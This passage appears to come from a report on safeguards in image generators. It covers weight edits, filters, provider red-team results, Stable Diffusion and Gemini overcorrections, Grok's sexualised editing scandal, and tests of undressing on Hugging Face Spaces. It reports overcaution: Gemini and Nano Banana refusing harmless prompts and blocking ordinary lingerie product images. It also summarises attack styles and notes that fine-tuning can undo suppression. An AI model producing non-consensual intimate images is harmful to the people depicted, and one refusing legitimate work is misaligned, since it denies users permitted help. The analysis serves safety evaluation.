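Anatomy, breastfeeding and art history are especially hard to test automatically, because a correct picture may contain what the detector looks for. NudeNet would flag an accurate picture of breastfeeding as unsafe, so an edit that spoiled every such picture would get a better safety score. People would have to judge whether each picture was both acceptable and correct, for example whether a medical student could learn from an anatomy diagram.

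## What deployed image generators show

The edits and steering methods described so far come from research papers. The companies that offer image generators to the public describe their safeguards in less detail. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, say they change a model's weights to suppress particular concepts. OpenAI and Google do not say this in the documents discussed below, and none of the four companies mentions steering.

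### What providers say they use

*FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs' model card for a 32-billion-parameter transformer that people can download after accepting a licence, has the clearest statement about concept suppression. The company first filtered several kinds of sexual image and known child sexual abuse material out of the training data. It then fine-tuned the model over several rounds, "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model". The aim was to stop people from making child abuse images or intimate pictures of real people without their consent, from either a text prompt or an uploaded photo. The fine-tuning edits the model's weights, but the card doesn't name the method or list the concepts.

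Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes a test in which an outside firm, Cinder, ran about 3,800 attack prompts on five FLUX.2 models and on competitors' open models. Some prompts disguised the request with a harmless context or built a forbidden picture from innocent parts, while others were requests to undress or de-age someone in a photo. Human labellers judged the output. Fine-tuning reduced the number of vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the models, and the released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models.

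These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often attacks still succeed. If 500 of 1,000 attacks had succeeded before fine-tuning, 115 would still succeed after a 77 per cent cut and 10 after a 98 per cent cut.

Black Forest Labs also argues that safety and performance are compatible, because its models still rank near the top in general image quality. The ranking shows that a model with suppressed concepts can compete with the best open models, but not how the suppression affected the model's usefulness or image quality. Measuring that would require testing the same model on harmless prompts before and after the safety training.

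Stability AI describes a similar approach in its annual transparency report, which covers April 2024 to April 2025. It filters its training data, then uses fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs", small trained add-ons like the modules in MACE. If testers find that a model can produce harmful content, the company fine-tunes it further to remove "those concepts" before release. The testers use prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a stand-in for child abuse material, and report no problems with any of the company's models.

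That result covers only one kind of harm. Xue and colleagues' detectors flagged nearly half of the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated from I2P prompts, which cover a wider range of harms.

OpenAI relies on checks outside the image generator. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI filters the training data and uses a language model to screen each request before generation. A second model examines the prompt together with any uploaded image, and later the finished picture. The card doesn't mention weight edits or steering against specific concepts.

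OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release:

| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |

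For sexual content, the system's safety comes almost entirely from blocking. Weight edits and steering are meant to produce a safe picture for these prompts instead. The card doesn't report how many harmless requests the system blocks, so its results don't show how much the blocking hinders ordinary users.

*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the generator also known as Nano Banana 2, lists data filtering, two kinds of fine-tuning and product-level safety filters. Fine-tuning could make a model avoid certain subjects, but the card doesn't describe any technique aimed at a specific concept. Data filtering for a related model covers pornographic and violent material, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

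Two user complaints suggest that Google's filters also block legitimate work, though they don't establish how common this is. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie trade complains that the service blocks ordinary product images. Another post, *Nano Banana Pro suddenly blocking non-NSFW ecommerce underwear images with IMAGE_SAFETY error*, reports the same problem even with the setting that permits sexual content switched on.

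Safeguards don't always improve with new releases. In October 2026, researchers found that some newer commercial models were worse than their predecessors at blocking attempts to produce nude images, according to EURweb.

### Two safeguards that overshot

Stability AI filtered NSFW images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022 because the model's weights would be public. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model can't safely learn about both children and pornography, since users could combine them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports his conclusion that one of the two had to be removed.

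The filter was a classifier that estimated the probability that an image was unsafe. For version 2.0, the developers used a threshold of 0.1, according to the model card text reproduced in *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*. The filter would therefore have excluded a beach photograph with a score of 0.3, even though that score meant the image was more likely safe than unsafe.

The resulting model was better at buildings, landscapes and wildlife but worse at people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". For version 2.1, released a few weeks after 2.0, the company raised the threshold to 0.98, which would have let in the beach photograph, and trained the model further. It reported better anatomy and hands.

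It is less clear how much safety the company gave up, because the earlier tests of versions 2.0 and 2.1 used different prompts and counted different harms.

Similar complaints returned in June 2024, when Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced badly distorted bodies, especially of women lying on grass. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, some users again blamed the removal of adult images from the training data, but Techzine calls this speculation. Stability AI admitted that the release had not fully met its standards. That October, it announced version 3.5 with a picture of a woman lying on grass, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024).

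To improve fairness, Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people, which helps with prompts such as "doctor" that leave gender and ethnicity open. But Gemini also varied ethnicity when this was historically inaccurate, for example by drawing Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era. In February 2024, Google paused all generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had separately become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

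The fairness scores used in the steering experiments would not have detected this mistake. The deviation ratio treats an even mix as ideal for every prompt, so a model would get a perfect score for showing all ethnicities equally often among Nazi-era soldiers. A useful test would also need prompts for which an even mix is wrong.

Google began letting users generate images of people again in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, but did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. Google DeepMind now evaluates its image models for representation as well as content safety. Its models may still be too cautious, since Nano Banana 2 often refused prompts about race in *IMPLICIT-Bench*.

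Observing products can't isolate the effect of a single safeguard, because companies usually change several things at once. Many users blamed Stability AI for deliberately removing artists' styles from version 2.0, but Mostaque attributed the loss to a new text encoder whose training data contained fewer artists. Version 2.1 combined a looser filter with additional training, so the filter change may not fully explain why human figures recovered. Black Forest Labs' comparison of earlier and later versions of the same models comes closer to an experiment, but it combines the effects of several rounds of fine-tuning and doesn't measure image quality.

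### Grok's image editing

On 24 December 2025, Elon Musk encouraged people to try a new image editing feature in Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users soon began sexualising pictures of women and, in some cases, children. Requests surged after Musk posted an edited image of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

According to a column in The Progressive by a Human Rights Watch employee, Grok produced roughly 4.4 million images on the social network X in nine days, and nearly half contained sexualised imagery of women. The column doesn't explain how the images were counted.

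The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, according to The Hans India's *Grok Adds Safety Toggle to Curb Misuse of AI Image Features*. The group extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images. It described the period as two weeks, which may partly explain why its total is higher than the other estimate, and the two may also define "sexualised" differently. Neither counts victims, because some images showed invented people and one person could appear in many.

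On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it promised to stop all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and to block users from generating such images where they are illegal. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had moved to ban Grok temporarily, and several other governments had opened investigations or demanded action.

Months later, xAI added a setting that lets people block Grok from altering images of them. Early users reported that it worked mainly when someone summoned Grok in a reply on X. All of these measures restrict who can use the feature or what they can ask for, and xAI did not announce any change to what the underlying model can generate.

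### Editing models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open AI models, also hosts "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined how easily people could use Spaces to undress someone in a photo.

The nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces each received the same plain request, to keep the pose and face of the person in a photo but make her topless. The person was AI-generated to minimise harm. Seven models complied, so most needed no special trick. Because each model received only one request, the test can't show how often each would comply.

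The researchers also had a language model inspect the code of popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generation task. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces that output images or video showed any sign of checking the results, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Most of those that checked results used Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Code inspection could miss filters that run elsewhere, such as on an outside service that a Space calls.

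Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions, which an AI model classified and the researchers partly checked by hand. The model labelled 73 per cent as sexual, and 83 per cent of those (about 650, or six in ten of all submissions) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. About 50 requests targeted a minor.

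The researchers kept no information about users, so a few persistent people could have sent many of the requests. People whose requests ChatGPT or Gemini blocked may also be more likely to use such pages. The result is therefore weak evidence about image editing in general, but it is strong evidence of demand on an open platform, especially since the researchers did not advertise their Spaces as sexual.

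In August 2026, AI Forensics followed up with a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, which would let a platform find the worst cases without reading every prompt. The European Parliament had already approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, subject to adoption by the Council of the EU.

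### Why suppressing a concept can't establish consent

Suppose a woman uploads a photo of herself and asks for a version in a bikini, and a stranger then uploads the same photo with the same request. Only the stranger's request is abusive, but a weight edit, a steering method or a filter that uses only the prompt and the images must treat both requests alike, because the inputs and the possible outputs are the same.

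Concept suppression can also produce a harmful picture. Schramowski and colleagues' steering replaced nudity with a bikini, which is a success when the person is invented. But putting real women in bikinis without their consent was part of the abuse on Grok, and a detector that looks for exposed genitals would flag neither kind of picture.

Suppression can still prevent some of this abuse. A model that can't draw nudity can't produce a nude picture of anyone, whether or not they consent. To stop the bikini edits in the same way, a developer would have to suppress swimwear as well, which would block many more harmless pictures than suppressing nudity does.

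Suppressing the names or faces of particular people would help little. Only 3.6 per cent of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin collected involved recognisable individuals such as celebrities. The rest showed people no developer would think to put on a blocklist, and some of them may have been AI-generated.

Black Forest Labs used a more practical stand-in for consent. Cinder's labellers considered, among other factors, whether the person in a picture was undressed and still identifiable. This is much closer to the harm than nudity alone because it takes into account whose body the picture appears to show. It would still count a picture the person had agreed to, and could miss a humiliating picture of someone fully dressed. OpenAI's joint check of the prompt and uploaded photo can similarly detect an attempt to undress someone, but it can't determine who gave permission.

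Some safeguards use information from the person affected. Grok's setting lets people refuse edits in advance, but it works only on Grok. OpenAI says in a letter published by the office of US senator Jeanne Shaheen that it compares uploads with digital fingerprints from Take It Down, a service that helps remove intimate images taken when the person shown was under 18. These fingerprints only help with images that someone has already reported.

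### Downloaded weights and hosted services

A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply steering or filters to every request and change them quickly. X restricted Grok's image editing for all users within weeks. But it had launched the feature without effective restrictions, so hosting a model lets a company enforce safeguards but doesn't ensure that it will.

Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights decides whether to use safeguards, and can remove steering as well as filters. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* states that the company filters prompts and outputs in its hosted services, but the safeguard it lists for the models themselves is filtered training data. Black Forest Labs requires users of FLUX.2 [dev] to run filters or review images manually, and says it may check known operators at random. The AI Forensics results suggest that few people who put models online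 add safeguards voluntarily. In IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, Bouchaud says that developers could have added them but many had not.

A weight edit has a clear advantage here because it is part of the file people download. This matters most for the smallest FLUX.2 models, which are designed to run on users' own computers. Black Forest Labs released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters, so the only safeguards every copy is sure to start with are those from training and fine-tuning.

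The edit may not last, because earlier experiments found that even harmless fine-tuning can bring back a suppressed concept. People fine-tune open models a great deal, and Hugging Face lists 65 add-ons and 26 fine-tuned versions for FLUX.2 [dev] alone. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation did not directly measure robustness to such changes. The company expects its edits to mean that an attacker needs more expertise, data and computing power, which is plausible but untested. In 2022, Mostaque answered complaints of censorship by pointing out that users could fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.0 to restore the missing material.

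Companies also can't recall copies of a model if they discover a weakness after release. Even if nobody manages to undo an edit, it protects people only from that one model. Someone who wants to create a nude image of a stranger can try another, and seven of the nine models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested would have done it on the first request.
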